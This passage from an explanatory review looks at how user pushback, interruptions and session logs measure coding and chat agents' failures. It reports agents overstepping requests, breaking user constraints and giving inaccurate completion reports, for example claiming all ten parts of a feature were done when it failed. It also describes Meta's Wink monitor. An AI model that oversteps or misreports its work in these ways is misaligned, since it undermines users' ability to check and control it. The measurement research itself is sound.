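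Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misread requests to underspecified instructions. For instance, a developer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a page of memes. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent could have avoided this by asking a short question. But underspecified instructions accounted for only about 15% of all the episodes, so better questions would not prevent most of the problems developers complained about.

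Overreach often began when the agent treated a question as an instruction. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the slide's proportions, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be landscape. The developer had asked only for an explanation, so the change was a side effect in the strict sense.

An agent's inaccurate reports particularly weaken users' control because users rely on those reports to decide what to check. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were finished, but the developer got a database error when trying the feature. The episode appears in the data only because the developer tried it.

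About 90% of episodes took effort from the developer and reduced their trust but did no damage to the project, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the visible resolutions required the developer to push back. That figure is weak evidence of whether agents can correct themselves, because the study only included problems that developers had objected to, so mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed first would rarely appear in it.

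### Editors, command lines and changes over time

Agents in a code editor usually work beside the developer, who can see the files change. Command-line agents tend to receive broader jobs and more often deploy software or use outside services. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes per 100 user turns in editors and 5 on the command line. The command-line episodes more often involved broken constraints, and any damage they caused more often reached beyond the code, for example to a live website.

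The lower rate on the command line doesn't mean that those agents were more faithful, because developers who watch less closely have fewer chances to object, and the two groups used different agents for different tasks. The difference in broken constraints is more reliable, since it remained when Tang and colleagues compared only SpecStory sessions.

Tang and colleagues found 5 episodes per 100 command-line turns, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in almost half, even though most of the command-line sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The rates differ because the researchers counted different things. Baumann and colleagues labelled every message, including changes of direction, whereas Tang and colleagues counted each misunderstanding once, however many messages it took to fix, and dropped cases with weak evidence. A pushback rate therefore means little without its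 definition, and rates from different studies are not comparable.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a shrinking share of episodes, while the shares of broken constraints and inaccurate reports grew. A category's share can grow even as it becomes less frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns and the share with broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, broken constraints would fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 turns.

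The trend in broken constraints also holds for editors and command lines separately. The increase in inaccurate reports is not statistically significant in either setting alone, so some of the overall rise may come from the growing use of command-line agents, which had more such reports to begin with. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following instructions and reporting honestly, because tests can check code automatically. This explanation fits the trend in broken constraints, but researchers cannot test it with logs.

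### Checking the agent's actions directly

An evaluator can also look for problems in the agent's actions instead of waiting for users to complain. Nanda, Khan and colleagues did this in *Wink* (2026) at Meta, where thousands of developers use an internal coding agent. The researchers read sessions that users had marked with a "dislike", listed the common problems, and had a language model look for them in nearly 43,000 other sessions. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of these sessions and made unrequested changes in 6.6%. When repetitive loops and failed tool calls are also counted, 29.2% of the sessions had at least one problem.

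This method can catch a broken instruction that the user never noticed. It can also flag something the user didn't mind, like the candidates that Tang and colleagues discarded. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of the classifier's flags to be correct, but a classifier that meets this standard may still miss many problems.

Wink is a system that watches a coding agent as it works and sends it a hidden reminder when it seems to go wrong. In one example, a user had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. After a reminder, it used the tool. In a 15-day experiment, researchers turned on the reminders for half of Meta's live traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session in that half than in the other.

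The effect is small, but it is easier to interpret than most changes in pushback. Users could not see the reminders, and the two halves ran at the same time, so there is little reason to think that one group checked less. But the experiment did not measure whether the final code met the engineers' intentions any better. Nanda and colleagues also mention that a reminder sometimes led the agent to stop and ask the user. They call the extra turns "not ideal" but consider the reminders justified. The extra turn was a benefit for users who wanted to make that decision themselves.

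### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

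Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Counting only approvals would suggest that experienced users had given up control, while counting only interruptions would suggest that the agent suited them worse. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions even if they supervised the same way.

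Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In 7% of interruptions the user already had enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Users were changing their requirements in 5%, which is consistent with the small number of users who changed their minds in SWE-chat. Counting every interruption as an error would misclassify many of them.

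The sources disagree about how often Claude Code asks questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found that it asked less often. They may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate their measure with a tool that presents structured options, so they might have missed questions asked in ordinary replies. In Anthropic's data, when the agent stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to ask for approval 11% of the time. These categories are more informative than the total because they show which decisions the agent left to the user.

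In its study of expertise, Anthropic also had a model list the main decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This comes close to measuring actual control decision by decision, but it doesn't show whether users got to make the decisions that mattered to them. For example, choosing which card to charge for a flight is a decision about how to do the task, but many travellers would not want to leave it to an agent.

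### Conversations outside coding

There is less evidence from other kinds of work. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

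The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. The transcript often can't show whether they gave up or got what they needed. Another common pattern was the "silent mismatch", in which the reply answers a different question plausibly enough that nobody mentions it.

The 79% figure overstates how often people stay silent when they could have complained. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so no objection could appear. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures had no visible sign, so complaints are still a poor count of failures.

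The models in WildChat are from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof had newer ones answer 2,000 of the same requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were again invisible. The second finding was almost inevitable because each test conversation ended with the model's reply, with no user to respond.

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof compared users by how skilfully they seemed to work with the AI. A model judge found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users' conversations. The skilled users took on harder tasks, and more of the failures in their conversations were visible because they objected and asked for changes. A developer who ranked users by how often they complained could conclude that the system served the least skilled users best.

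The comparison is partly circular, because the judge rated users as skilled when they refined and questioned the output, which also makes failures visible. The comparison does not prove that learning to push back leads to better results, but it is a reason to compare pushback only among users with similar habits and tasks.

### What leaves no trace

Users can't complain about problems they don't know about, such as an agent charging a traveller's personal card without saying so. They may also fix a problem without mentioning it, as when a programmer corrects a line in the editor, and pushback counts will miss this. Code survival catches some of these repairs by comparing the agent's work with the commit, but few other kinds of work have such a record. If a traveller phones the airline to change a seat the agent booked, neither the conversation nor the agent's log will show it.

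SWE-chat omits abandoned sessions in which the user discards everything, because its logging tool publishes a session only with a commit. The average success rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero. The real share is unknown. Anthropic's records include abandoned sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novice users failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Public logs may therefore omit more of the failures of inexperienced users, who probably need the most help.

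These logs also come from volunteers. The developers in SWE-chat and SpecStory work on public projects and agreed to publish their conversations, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Programmers at private companies may give different instructions and tolerate different mistakes. The logs also include few people who use agents to book travel or handle money.

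A fall in pushback is therefore hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, so the fall seems to reflect better work. In the vibe-coding sessions, users kept more of the code while the scanner found more weaknesses, so they seem to have been checking less.

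A steady rate of pushback can be misleading too, because people give better agents harder jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of Codex, its coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Pushback in SWE-chat stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, but agents may have improved while their tasks became harder.

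To tell whether users push back less because an agent does better work or because they check it less, an evaluator can randomly assign users to two versions of the agent and measure the results independently of the users' reactions. The evaluator can also sample sessions without pushback, show those users a list of the agent's actions, and ask which ones they would have stopped. If they object to very few, they were probably satisfied, but if they object to many, the agent was making decisions that they wanted to make themselves.
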